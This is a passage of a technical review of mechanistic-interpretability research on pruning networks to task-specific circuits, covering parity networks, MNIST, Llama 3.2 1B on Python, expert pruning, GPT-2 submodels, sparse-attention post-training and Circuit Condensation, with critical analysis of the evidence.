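Michaud and colleagues ran the penalised training for 10,000 steps on {0,1,2}, with 2,000 samples per step and $\lambda = 0.001$. The tangled connections became sparse. After recomputing the ablation scores, they could prune much more of the network without losing the {0,1,2} task. They could not recover the {3,4,5} task at any level of sparsity.

That last result suggests that the penalised training had destroyed {3,4,5} before the pruning started. The penalty is a plausible cause, because neurons that served only {3,4,5} no longer helped to reduce the loss, so nothing opposed the penalty's pull towards zero, much as weight decay removed the memorised answers in modular addition. But the network also trained for 10,000 steps without any samples of {3,4,5}, and networks often forget tasks they are no longer trained on. A run of the same length without the penalty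 would separate the two causes, but Michaud and colleagues don't report one. The detailed curves for pruning after the penalised training also come from a single network, while the 25 curves across seeds and widths all show pruning before that training.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, compared several penalties more systematically. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and learned five calculations on the same pair of 7-bit inputs: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. For each calculation, they set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much the output changed. They then kept the weights with the largest effects, up to a quarter of each layer, removed the rest and tested the network. They did this for 30 networks in each condition.

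Without a penalty, the subnetworks used nearly a full quarter of the weights and still lost some accuracy. With a strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights, they were much smaller and almost as accurate as the full network. A penalty of the same strength on squared weights gave larger and less accurate subnetworks. This agrees with the $n$-neuron example, in which penalizing the sum of squares does not concentrate the computation in fewer neurons.

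Shi and colleagues also scored how far each weight's influence was limited to a single calculation. In the last block of hidden weights, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with the strong absolute-size penalty. The first block stayed much less specialised, so even these sparse networks shared some computation across calculations. All five calculations use the same two inputs, so the early layers can share some of the processing. The parity subtasks use separate bits but share the way their results are combined.

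Shi and colleagues applied penalties from the first step of training. Their experiments show that a penalty can lead a network to develop compact subnetworks for its tasks, but they can't show that a network trained without one already contains such subnetworks.

### Whether recovery training revived an old mechanism

Michaud and colleagues argue that in their case, if performance recovers after pruning, some of the mechanism must have survived. Recovery training uses only composite samples, and they hold that 1,000 steps are too few to learn the composite subtask from scratch.

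The evidence comes from a separate experiment with 4 control bits, 64 task bits and 4 bits per subtask. They trained 40 networks on {0,1,2,3} alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion samples. They trained another 40 on a mixture that also contained the four simple subtasks. Of these, 27 learned {0,1,2,3} within the same number of samples, most of them within 200 million. Learning the composite subtask alone was therefore extremely hard, but it was a different composite subtask from the one in the pruning experiments:

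| Training run | Bits in the parity | Steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite samples only | 16 of 64 | 1,000,000 | 2 billion |
| Recovery training | 9 of 18 | 1,000 | 5 million |
| Group lasso training | 9 of 18 | 10,000 | 20 million |

There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, and 48,620 ways to choose 9 out of 18. With 18 task bits there are also only 262,144 different strings for the composite subtask, so the recovery run goes through each about 19 times on average. In the 64-bit setting, the same string would almost never appear twice.

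The theoretical result that Michaud and colleagues cite doesn't close the gap, because it is informative only for parities much larger than nine bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that the number of steps needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its number of bits. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with random noise added at every step. For a run of 1,000 steps, the probability that the theorem guarantees is above zero only if the parity has about 125 bits or more.

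Experiments on small parities are more relevant, though also inconclusive. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of up to 4 bits out of 30. Given a suitable learning rate, every kind learned them within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, not far from the 48,620 possible sets in the pruning experiments. A network might learn the 9-bit parity in tens of thousands of steps if only the number of possible sets mattered, but other factors matter too. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem also covers the parity of every bit in the string, where there is only one possible set. Barak and colleagues found that training time rises steeply with the number of bits in the parity, and in a million trials they saw no network succeed by luck very early in training.

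So 1,000 steps are probably too few to learn {0,1,2} from random weights, but the 40 failures don't establish this. A direct test would train a network of the pruned size, with new random weights, on {0,1,2} for 1,000 steps. Michaud and colleagues don't report this test for the 18-bit task.

Even if it failed, that wouldn't show that the original circuit survived the pruning, because the network might have kept only some of the circuit's parts. If the first layer still computes the parity of each triple, the network only has to learn the parity of three values, which is easy. Michaud and colleagues likewise attribute the success of their mixed training to the networks learning the small parities in the first hidden layer and combining them in the second. In support, they found that networks with one hidden layer learned the composite subtask more slowly and less often, succeeding in 19 of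 40 runs. Widening that layer to match the number of weights in the deeper networks did not help, with 16 of 40 runs succeeding.

The one-layer networks still did better than the networks trained on composite samples alone, even though they had no second layer in which to combine anything. The simple subtasks must have helped them in some other way, perhaps by making the relevant bits stand out. A pruned network may keep that advantage, and recovery training could then build a partly new computation from old weights. Michaud and colleagues conclude only that the mechanisms were "somewhat preserved", and the evidence supports about that much. Likewise, when a little training restores {3,4,5}, some of its parts must have survived, but the network may not have had a working circuit for it before that training.

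The relearning argument is weaker still for the group lasso run. That run had ten times as many steps as recovery training and four times as many samples. Its samples total only 1% of the 2 billion on which the 40 networks failed, so the run would still look short if the 64-bit result carried over to 18 bits. The larger problem is that the network never had to relearn anything. It could already solve {0,1,2} when the penalised training began, and the loss discouraged any change that would have stopped it from doing so. In the ten-neuron example, the penalty would make small differences between the neurons grow until one of them produced the whole output, which would stay close to 1 throughout. A network can move a computation in this way, or replace it with another, without learning the parity from scratch. The difficulty of learning the parity is therefore weak evidence about whether the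 compact subnetwork is old or new.

The network could also end up computing the answer in one of several ways. Shoshani and Shamir describe an exact solution that doesn't use triples, in which a single hidden layer of ten neurons computes the parity of nine bits from the total number of ones. A network could work through the triples before the penalty and count all nine bits afterwards, and its answers on {0,1,2} would be the same. To tell these cases apart, one could look for the parities of the triples in the hidden layers before and after the penalised training, or ablate everything in the original network except the neurons that later survived. Michaud and colleagues report neither test. They say the penalty is meant to make the network move its features into fewer neurons, which is a different aim from finding a subnetwork that it already used.

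## Cutting a digit classifier and Llama 3.2 1B down to one domain

After the parity networks, Michaud and colleagues tried the same methods on two broader tasks, recognising even digits and predicting the text of Python files. Each task covers a whole domain instead of one well-defined behaviour, so there is no small hand-built solution to compare the pruned networks with.

### Even digits

MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Michaud and colleagues started with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They wanted a smaller network that could classify the even digits alone with at least 97% accuracy.

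One way to get a small network is to train it from scratch on even digits. Another is distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one (the teacher). The student then learns more than the right answer. For an untidy 6, it also learns how much probability the teacher gives to 0 and to 8. Because a good teacher gives nearly all the probability to one class, distillation usually flattens the probabilities by dividing the logits $z$ by a temperature $T$:

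$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If two logits differ by 10, one class is about 22,000 times as probable as the other at a temperature of $T=1$, but only 1.65 times as probable at $T=20$, the value used here.

Michaud and colleagues compared these two methods with two kinds of pruning, both applied to the large network. In one, they trained it on even digits with the group lasso penalty, removed each neuron when the norm of its weights fell below 0.05, and dropped the penalty once few enough neurons remained. In the other, they removed the neurons with the lowest attribution scores all at once and then ran recovery training. For every method, they recorded how many neurons the small network had and how many training images it took to reach 97%.

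For a given number of neurons, both kinds of pruning needed fewer images than distillation or training from scratch, especially in the larger networks. The other two methods could not reliably reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, about 1% of the original 2,400, while aggressive pruning could go lower. The group lasso was very sensitive to its settings. It often worked best to cut quickly to the final size, accept the drop in accuracy, and then train without the penalty.

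The surviving neurons were evidently a better starting point than random weights, but this doesn't show that the large network had a separate circuit for even digits. A small network can learn this task from scratch, so recovery training may have rebuilt much of the skill. For parity, Michaud and colleagues argued that recovery training had too few steps to relearn the task, but that argument doesn't apply here. They also didn't test the pruned networks on odd digits, so we don't know how specialized these networks had become.

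### Python in Llama 3.2 1B

Llama 3.2 1B is a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters. Its task was to predict the next token in Python files from GitHub. These files contain English comments, arithmetic and variable names from many subjects, so the task requires much more than knowledge of Python's rules.

Michaud and colleagues pruned MLP neurons and, in some experiments, dimensions of the residual stream. A residual dimension is one entry in the vector that every layer reads and adds to. Removing it deletes the weights that read or write that entry in every layer.

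With the weights frozen, removing even a small share of the neurons raised the loss quickly. Michaud and colleagues then trained copies of the model on Python for 70,000 steps with the group lasso at three strengths. These copies started with a slightly higher loss, but it rose much more slowly under pruning. After cuts of 30%, 63% and 80% of the neurons, further training on Python recovered the lost performance, and it did the same for a copy that had never had the group lasso. Each group lasso run took three days on one GPU and recovery took one day, so they judged it more efficient to skip the penalty, prune the model and then retrain it.

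For the comparison with distillation, they cut the model to six sizes. An MLP weight connects one neuron to one residual dimension, so it survives only if both do, while an attention weight depends only on the residual dimension. The last two columns follow from this:

| Neurons removed | Residual dimensions removed | MLP weights left | Attention weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
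| 80% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 95% | 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 10% |

Michaud and colleagues distilled Llama 3.1 8B into students of nine sizes, from 4 layers to 32, at a temperature of 2. They also trained networks of the same sizes from scratch. For a given size and amount of Python text, the pruned models reached a substantially lower loss than either the distilled or the from-scratch networks.

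Michaud and colleagues call this result tentative, partly because they didn't adjust the training settings for each model size. The comparison also favours pruning, because the pruned models kept weights from Llama's original training and the students started from random ones. They cite earlier work in which pretraining the student improved distillation substantially. For someone who already has a general model and wants a small Python model, pruning looks like the better choice, but we can't infer from this result how the general model handled Python.

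### Random pruning does about as well

The most informative experiment on that question was a control. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama again, but chose the neurons and residual dimensions at random instead of by attribution score. Right after the cut, the model pruned by score was better. Recovery training then closed the gap. With 50% of the neurons and 20% of the residual dimensions gone, the model pruned by score matched the original's loss of about 1.3 nats after 5,365 steps. At the same step, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. (A loss of 1.3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 27% for the correct next token.)

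Michaud and colleagues conclude that Llama doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, at least none that attribution pruning can find. If Llama had separate Python neurons and the score could identify them, pruning by score would spare them, while random pruning would destroy about half. One would then expect the model pruned by score to stay ahead of the randomly pruned one, but it didn't. Good performance after recovery training is therefore no evidence that a skill had a localised circuit, because a randomly pruned model can also perform well after that training.

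The qualification about attribution pruning matters because the score may be crude. Michaud and colleagues compared attribution scores with the true effects of ablation on one batch of Python files. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions, so pruning residual dimensions by score was close to pruning them at random. Even the neuron scores measured each neuron only with all the others present. *PALS* (2026), which studies how to divide a cut among a model's layers, reports that gradient-based scores gave worse divisions than chance.

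Even a perfectly accurate ablation score on Python files would not identify neurons specific to Python, because neurons that matter for all text would also score high.

A broad domain could also produce this result. If predicting Python files uses most of the model's abilities, any half of its neurons will include many useful ones. In tests of Circuit Condensation, a method that alternates pruning with retraining, a control that removed parts in random order gave the opposite result on much narrower tasks.

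Finally, recovery training may rebuild the skill from whatever is left. If these runs used the same batches as the training from scratch, their 5,365 steps covered up to 350 million tokens of Python. *ShortOPD* (2026) shows how much can depend on this training. It retrained one pruned version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct several times, changing only the prompts. With a mixture of maths, code and general instructions, the model scored 62.70 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without the maths prompts, it scored 8.04 after the same number of steps. Without the code prompts, it scored 0.61 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Pruning had evidently left no working maths or programming ability that training on the other prompts could restore. The training may have repaired damaged mechanisms or built new ones, and we can't tell which from the scores.

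The standard for success was also lenient. The original Llama had no extra training on this Python data, so a pruned model could match it even if pruning removed some ability, because the extra training could make up for the loss. An unpruned model trained for the same 5,365 steps would be a stricter comparison.

### Evidence from other models

Michaud and colleagues cite *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that random pruning is a strong baseline, particularly when the cut is small. The Llama run with exact figures is consistent with this, since it kept 40% of the MLP weights and 80% of the attention weights. The finding is less informative about the cuts that left 1% of the MLP weights.

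*DRPruning* (2024) reports that repeated pruning runs removed different parts of a model but produced no significant difference in perplexity (the exponential of the loss), and attributes this to interchangeable parameters. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) pruned individual weights in models with up to 72 billion parameters, then trained the remaining weights, a few layers at a time, to reproduce the original activations. After this retraining, the advantage of sophisticated scores over simple ones shrank as the models got larger. However, they didn't include random selection, and they aimed to preserve general ability rather than performance in one domain.

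Other results show that the choice of which parts to keep still matters. *ReCal* (2026) adjusts the pruning scores to protect the tokens that pruning harms most. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it reports better models after recovery than several established scores produced. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) found that text from the target domain was the best guide to which parts of a Llama model to keep, while general instructions were the best material for recovery. The study used only 1.5 million tokens per dataset for recovery and trained each model once. Score-guided pruning may keep its advantage when recovery is this short and lose it after hundreds of millions of tokens.

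The contrast with random pruning is sharpest in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token through a few of them. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) removed half of the 256 experts in every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without retraining. Jha chose which experts to remove using a score that combined the router's weight for an expert with the size of its output, measured mostly on coding text.

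| Version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | HumanEval+ problems solved | Perplexity on code |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 89.0% | 5.38 |
| Best half of the experts | 89.6% | 5.49 |
| Random half | 31.1% | 4.82 |

On MBPP+, another programming test, the best half scored 72.8%, down from 77.2%. Perplexity on general chat more than doubled, so the cut mainly damaged abilities other than programming. Random selection also failed badly on a second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. But Jha did not give the randomly pruned models any recovery training, so their failure corresponds to the gap that Michaud and colleagues saw just after the cut. Jha's results don't show whether training would have closed that gap.

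Michaud and colleagues compared their models by loss alone, but two versions of Llama with a loss of 1.3 might differ a lot in how well they write programs. In Jha's experiment, the random half of Qwen had lower perplexity on code than the full model, yet it solved only about a third as many problems because the text it generated became repetitive.

Qwen still solved 78.7% of the HumanEval+ problems with only a quarter of its experts left, even though the full model also used the others for coding. When Jha traced the full model's routing on its own solutions to coding problems, between 49% and 60% of the router's weight went to experts that this cut had removed. Jha also tried keeping the experts that mattered most for code relative to general text. At half size, this version solved 20.1% of the problems, worse than the version with a random half of the experts. This is probably because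 writing code also takes experts that handle every kind of text.

Other research does report neurons specific to Python. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) scored each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B separately for five programming languages, multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss. They counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other, and kept only the highest-scoring neurons. This gave 4,656 Python neurons, about 0.3% of the total. Setting a language's neurons to zero sharply reduced the model's ability to write code in that language but had little effect on its ability in the others.

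An older score, based on how evenly a neuron's activity is spread across languages, had failed the same test. Ablating the 2,752 neurons it labeled "Python" reduced success more in JavaScript (from 41% to 26%) than in Python (from 46% to 43%). *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used the same score on Llama 3.1 and identified language-specific neurons for most languages, but not for Java or C#.

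So a better score can find neurons that matter more for Python than for Java. This qualifies the conclusion that Llama has no Python neurons, but it doesn't produce a small Python model. The Python-specific neurons may be necessary for good Python, but they are far from sufficient. Yin and colleagues also describe a shared set of neurons that all five languages need, and a model that kept only the Python-specific ones would lose that set.

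### Extracting a submodel without retraining

Recovery training is the main obstacle to interpreting the Llama results, but pruning to a narrower task doesn't always require it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, pruned GPT-2 small to single tasks without changing the remaining weights. They mean-ablated each attention head and MLP in turn, working backwards from the last layer, and permanently removed any whose ablation raised the KL divergence from the original model by less than a set threshold.

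A component's average output is constant, so a fixed vector can replace the component, whose weights can then be deleted. The resulting smaller model runs on its own, unlike the circuits from Edge Pruning, which still need the full model.

The three tasks were predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym ("Chief Executive Officer" gives O), identifying the indirect object, as in the Mary and John sentences, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Each task used 150 or 250 example prompts per batch. The parameter counts exclude embeddings.

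| Task | Components pruned | Parameters removed | Accuracy | Accuracy of a distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | heads | 32.9% | 99.9% | 12.5% |
| Acronyms | heads and MLPs | 63.7% | 78.6% | 10.7% |
| Indirect object | heads | 28.7% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Indirect object | heads and MLPs | 72.3% | 96.5% | 2.1% |
| Later year | heads | 32.7% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Later year | heads and MLPs | 82.8% | 99.8% | 93.2% |

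Attention heads hold only a third of these parameters, so pruning heads alone can't remove more than that. The smallest model for the later-year task keeps about two of the 144 heads and three of the 12 MLPs. The distilled students were similar in size but mostly failed, which García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. A few hundred prompts are enough to choose which existing parts to keep, but not to train a transformer from random weights.

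Each of these tasks needs only one token at a fixed place in a familiar sentence, and this narrowness probably explains part of the contrast with Llama. The type of ablation probably matters too. Michaud and colleagues pruned by setting weights to zero. When García-Carrasco and colleagues used zero ablation on the acronym task, they could remove at most 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed, compared with 33% at full accuracy under mean ablation. Some of Llama's resistance to pruning may come from losing constant signals that later layers depend on, rather than from entangled skills.

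Since no weights changed, these submodels show that GPT-2 already contained parts sufficient for each task, though it may also rely on other parts. Earlier researchers had identified by hand the heads involved in the three tasks, and the submodels keep between 20% and 57% of them. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads contribute little and that a constant average can replace others. The smallest later-year model keeps a quarter of the heads in the hand-identified circuit and still gets 99.8% of the answers right.

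## GPT-2 and OLMo-7B retrained to use sparse attention

The language-model experiments so far all started from a task or domain and looked for the parts of the model that could handle it. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead first retrained whole models on general text, with a penalty on the connections that attention makes between tokens, and then searched for the circuits behind particular tasks. They used GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

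Two small transformers, both of which add two-digit numbers correctly, illustrate the aim. In the ordinary one, information about each digit spreads across all the token positions, and the attention patterns are very hard to read. In the first layer of the one trained with the penalty, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits that are added to produce it. In the second layer, it attends to a carried 1 only when there is one.

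### A gate on every connection

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key, $q_i \cdot k_j$, determines how much token $i$ takes from token $j$. The softmax function turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. These weights can be tiny but never zero, so penalizing them would still leave a little information flowing along every connection.

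Draye and colleagues therefore put an on/off gate $A_{ij}$ on each connection:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the softmax weight and $v_j$ is the value of token $j$. The model draws each gate at random as 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ gives the probability that it is open. Suppose a token can attend to three others, and the products are 8, 0 and −8. GPT-2 divides the products by 8 before the softmax, which gives:

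| Product of query and key | Softmax weight | Probability that the gate is open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.9997 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| −8 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |

The expected number of open gates is the sum of the last column, 1.5. The penalty is the same sum taken over every pair of tokens, in every head and layer. To keep a gate closed, the model has to learn a query and a key whose product is strongly negative. The weight of a closed connection does not pass to the others, so a head can close all its gates and contribute nothing. An ordinary head can't do this because its weights must add up to 1. Gradient descent can't adjust a random on/off choice directly, so training uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradients.

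The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so the original weights fit the new design without additions. Many gates that should have been open were closed at first, but both models recovered their old performance within a small number of steps.

Retraining leaves the number of weights unchanged but reduces how many positions exchange information on a given passage. Which gates open depends on the text, so a connection that is closed in one sentence may be open in the next.

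### Keeping the loss near its old value

The gates come from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a model that predicts how objects in a scene will move and was built to learn which objects affect one another. For example, it needs a connection between two billiard balls that are about to collide, but not between two that are far apart. Lei and colleagues found that a fixed penalty on connections was hard to set, because a strong one removed them all. They instead put a limit on the prediction error and let the penalty's strength adjust automatically.

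For a language model, the problem is to minimise the expected number of open gates while the loss stays at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad CE \le \tau$$

$CE$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$. In practice, training alternates between two kinds of step on one combined objective:

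$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_\theta\ \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| + \lambda\,(CE - \tau)\Big]$$

One step changes the weights $\theta$ to make the bracketed expression smaller, and the other changes the multiplier $\lambda$ to make it larger. If the loss is above the target, $CE - \tau$ is positive and $\lambda$ rises, so reducing the loss matters more in the next weight updates. If the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and closing gates matters more. Because $\lambda$ multiplies the loss here, rather than the penalty as in the group lasso, a larger $\lambda$ means less pressure to close gates.

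In the OLMo run, the pressure towards sparsity kept growing slowly while the loss stayed at its limit. Around step 100,000 the loss jumped, and the pressure eased until the model recovered.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections active after retraining | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training passages | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
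| Training steps | 1,200,000 | 400,000 |

The targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. The increase due to sparsity may be somewhat larger. The batch sizes imply that GPT-2 was retrained on roughly 20 billion tokens or more, all in very short passages, and a copy trained on the same text without the penalty might have ended below 3.48. The constraint also covers only the average loss on short passages. Draye and colleagues say that tasks that need dense or long-range attention deserve more study.

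The two percentages are similar but describe quite different amounts of attention. A token can attend to itself and to every earlier token, so a head has 2,080 possible connections in a 64-token passage and 131,328 in a 512-token one. If the percentages refer to passages of those lengths, a GPT-2 head keeps only four or five connections, and most tokens have no connections in that head. An OLMo head keeps about 578, or slightly more than one per token, which is about 16 times as many per token as a GPT-2 head keeps.

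An earlier version of the paper reports that deleting the original models' weak connections without retraining made the loss much worse. The test used GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters. The weights were frozen, and each head kept only its strongest few connections for each token. The original models did use their many weak connections, and retraining had to remove this dependence.

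### Searching for circuits after the retraining

To find the circuits, Draye and colleagues used activation patching, which is resample ablation applied to one head at a time. It compares a model's behaviour on a clean prompt and a corrupted one. In the later-year task, a clean prompt is "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", and the corrupted one has 1301 in place of 1363. After the clean prompt, the model should give higher probability to endings from 64 to 99, while after the corrupted one nearly any ending is valid. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, copies one head's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the model's predictions change. They change a lot if the head carries the starting year, and not at all if the head does the same thing on both prompts.

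The researchers ranked the heads by these effects. They kept the top few, froze the rest at a constant value, and added heads in ranked order until the circuit recovered 90% of the full model's preference for the right answer. They ranked edges between heads by attribution scores, because patching every edge separately would have taken too long.

Their clearest example is a copying task. GPT-2 must continue the prompt "AJEFCKLMOPQRSTVWZS, AJEFCKLMOPQRSTVWZ" with S. Language models usually do this by induction, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as using two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of the final S in the first string also records that the token before it was Z. An induction head at the end of the prompt, where the latest letter is Z, then attends to that position and copies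 the S.

Explaining 90% of the preference for S on this prompt took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 but only nine in the retrained model. In those nine, each token attends to a single earlier position at a fixed distance, the pattern expected from induction on a repeated sequence. A longer copying prompt gave a similar result for OLMo.

Four further tests used 20 prompts each. GPT-2 did the later-year task and the usual indirect-object sentences about Mary and John. OLMo did a harder version of the indirect-object task, in which a long account of the two people's dealings comes before the gift, and a docstring task, in which the model has to fill in the name of a function's argument in the function's description. Across the four tests, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Having 4.5 times fewer heads reduces the number of possible pairs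 of heads by a factor of about 20 at most, so in the test with 97 times fewer edges, the remaining heads must also have become less connected to one another.

These circuits can differ from prompt to prompt. Draye and colleagues also ranked the parts once for the whole task, using scores averaged over many prompts. The retrained models still needed fewer parts than the originals in most cases, but the retrained GPT-2 needed more heads on the later-year task. They suspect that it uses a different small circuit for different years, so the task as a whole requires many heads.

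The measured reduction also depends on the method used to find the heads. Ranking heads works badly when they can replace one another, and on the indirect-object task one ranking method kept far more of the original GPT-2's heads than Haider and colleagues' learned masks did. Some of the 61 heads in the copying circuit may also be there because of the ranking. The results support the narrower claim that simple ranking methods work better on the retrained models. Measuring how much smaller the computation itself has become would require using learned masks on both the original and retrained models.

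### Connections between features

The counts so far are of heads, but one head can carry many kinds of information. For GPT-2, Draye and colleagues also studied what the heads carry, using a cross-layer transcoder. This is a separate network that reproduces the outputs of a model's MLPs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use it to graph which features influence which others. When two features are at different tokens, attention carries the influence between them, and researchers can then look for the heads that carry it.

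On ten such graphs, explaining 90% of the influence between features took 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs (single connections between two tokens within a head). Computing the scores for one graph took minutes instead of hours because the researchers could skip closed gates, which carry no influence.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they traced how features related to "large" raise the score of "small". In the retrained model, five heads account for 80% of that influence, and all five read from the position of "large" and write to the last position. In the original model, reaching 80% takes more than forty heads. But a transcoder only approximates the MLPs, and each model needed its own, so part of any difference between the graphs could come from the approximations. Training a transcoder for OLMo would have cost too much.

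### What the smaller circuits describe

Neither the penalty nor the training text targeted years, opposites or people giving presents, so the small circuits can't be the result of fitting the model to the test. That is a serious worry when the extra training aims at the tested task, as it did when Michaud and colleagues cut Llama down to Python, and as it does in Circuit Condensation, which retrains a model for one named behaviour. A single retrained model also gave small circuits for several tasks, which is closer to claim (c) than a set of models specialised for separate tasks would be. But the tasks are few, and each requires the model to retrieve something from earlier in the prompt. Attention does this, so one would expect sparse attention to help most on such tasks.

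Draye and colleagues compared the circuits before and after retraining and found that they shared 40–50% of their top heads but only 5–10% of their edges. Some overlap would arise by chance, especially among the heads. On this evidence, retraining mostly replaced the original circuit, so how the original GPT-2 copies a letter can't be inferred from the nine heads. Draye and colleagues say that they do not aim to preserve the original circuit, though a version of the paper that predates the comparison presented sparse attention as a tool for surfacing the "minimal functional backbone" of a model's behaviour, which sounds like claim (b).

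In the retrained model, a closed gate shows that no information passed along that connection on that prompt. Researchers can see this without ablation, which requires choosing whether to replace the connection's value with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt.

An open gate is less informative. It shows that a head read the model's internal representation at a certain position, but that representation need not be mainly about the word there. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues made this objection to an earlier generation of sparse attention methods. On three text-classification tasks, they found only a weak relationship between the input words and the representations at the same positions. In induction, for example, the head that reads from the S retrieves information about the Z before it. Information can also travel in several hops, from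 one token to a second and then to a third. Lei and colleagues therefore penalised the total number of paths through all the layers. The penalty for GPT-2 and OLMo counts only the direct connections in each layer, so a model can satisfy it and still send information by long routes.

The penalty on open gates applies only to attention, but the retraining changed the MLPs too. It updated all of GPT-2's weights, and in OLMo it added trainable corrections to both the MLPs and the attention layers. The retraining could therefore have shifted computation from attention to the MLPs. The search for heads wouldn't reveal this, because it freezes heads and leaves every MLP running. The nine-head copying circuit still runs with all 12 of GPT-2's MLPs at full size, and each of the nine heads can do as much with the information it receives as it could before. Draye and colleagues suggest combining their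 method with ones that make other parts of the model sparse, such as OpenAI's method of training transformers in which most of the weights are zero.

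## Circuit Condensation: pruning and retraining eight language models in turn

Draye and colleagues retrained each model once, on general text, before looking for circuits in it. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrained models for one named behaviour at a time, alternating retraining with pruning. The work is a single-author preprint from August 2026, and all its results come from the author's own runs.

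The eight models were GPT-2 small, two Llama 3.2 models, two Gemma 3 models and three Qwen3 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The four behaviours were indirect object identification (the Mary and John sentences), subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" needs "are"), induction (repeating the word that followed the same cue earlier) and filling in argument names in Python docstrings. Pairing each model with each behaviour gave 32 settings, each run with three random seeds. In GPT-2, the method reduced the circuit for the Mary and John sentences to 58 of the model's 2,041 edges.

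### The task and its graph

Wang and colleagues explain GPT-2's answers on these sentences with a three-step algorithm: find all the names (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In their circuit, Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before, and write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together detect the same repetition in a different way. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from John, so they copy "Mary". Two Negative Name Movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which may guard against confident mistakes. The seventh class consists of eight backup heads, which take over when the Name Movers are missing.

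If GPT-2 works this way, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and GPT-2 then gave John a higher probability than Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 has 157 sources (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 25 destinations (the inputs of the 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, and the final logits). Each source connects to every later destination, which gives 2,041 edges. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in the same model, because their graph gives every head separate inputs for its query, key and value. In Senthil Kumar's graph, one edge into an attention layer feeds all 12 of its heads, so it corresponds to 36 edges in the larger graph.

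As in Edge Pruning, closed edges carry activations from a corrupted prompt. For the Mary and John sentences, the corrupted prompt changes only the second "John" to a third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". Nothing in that sentence favours Mary over John. With every edge closed, GPT-2 picks the right name 48.5% of the time.

### Ranking the edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives each edge an attribution score, the gradient-based estimate of how much closing it would change the loss:

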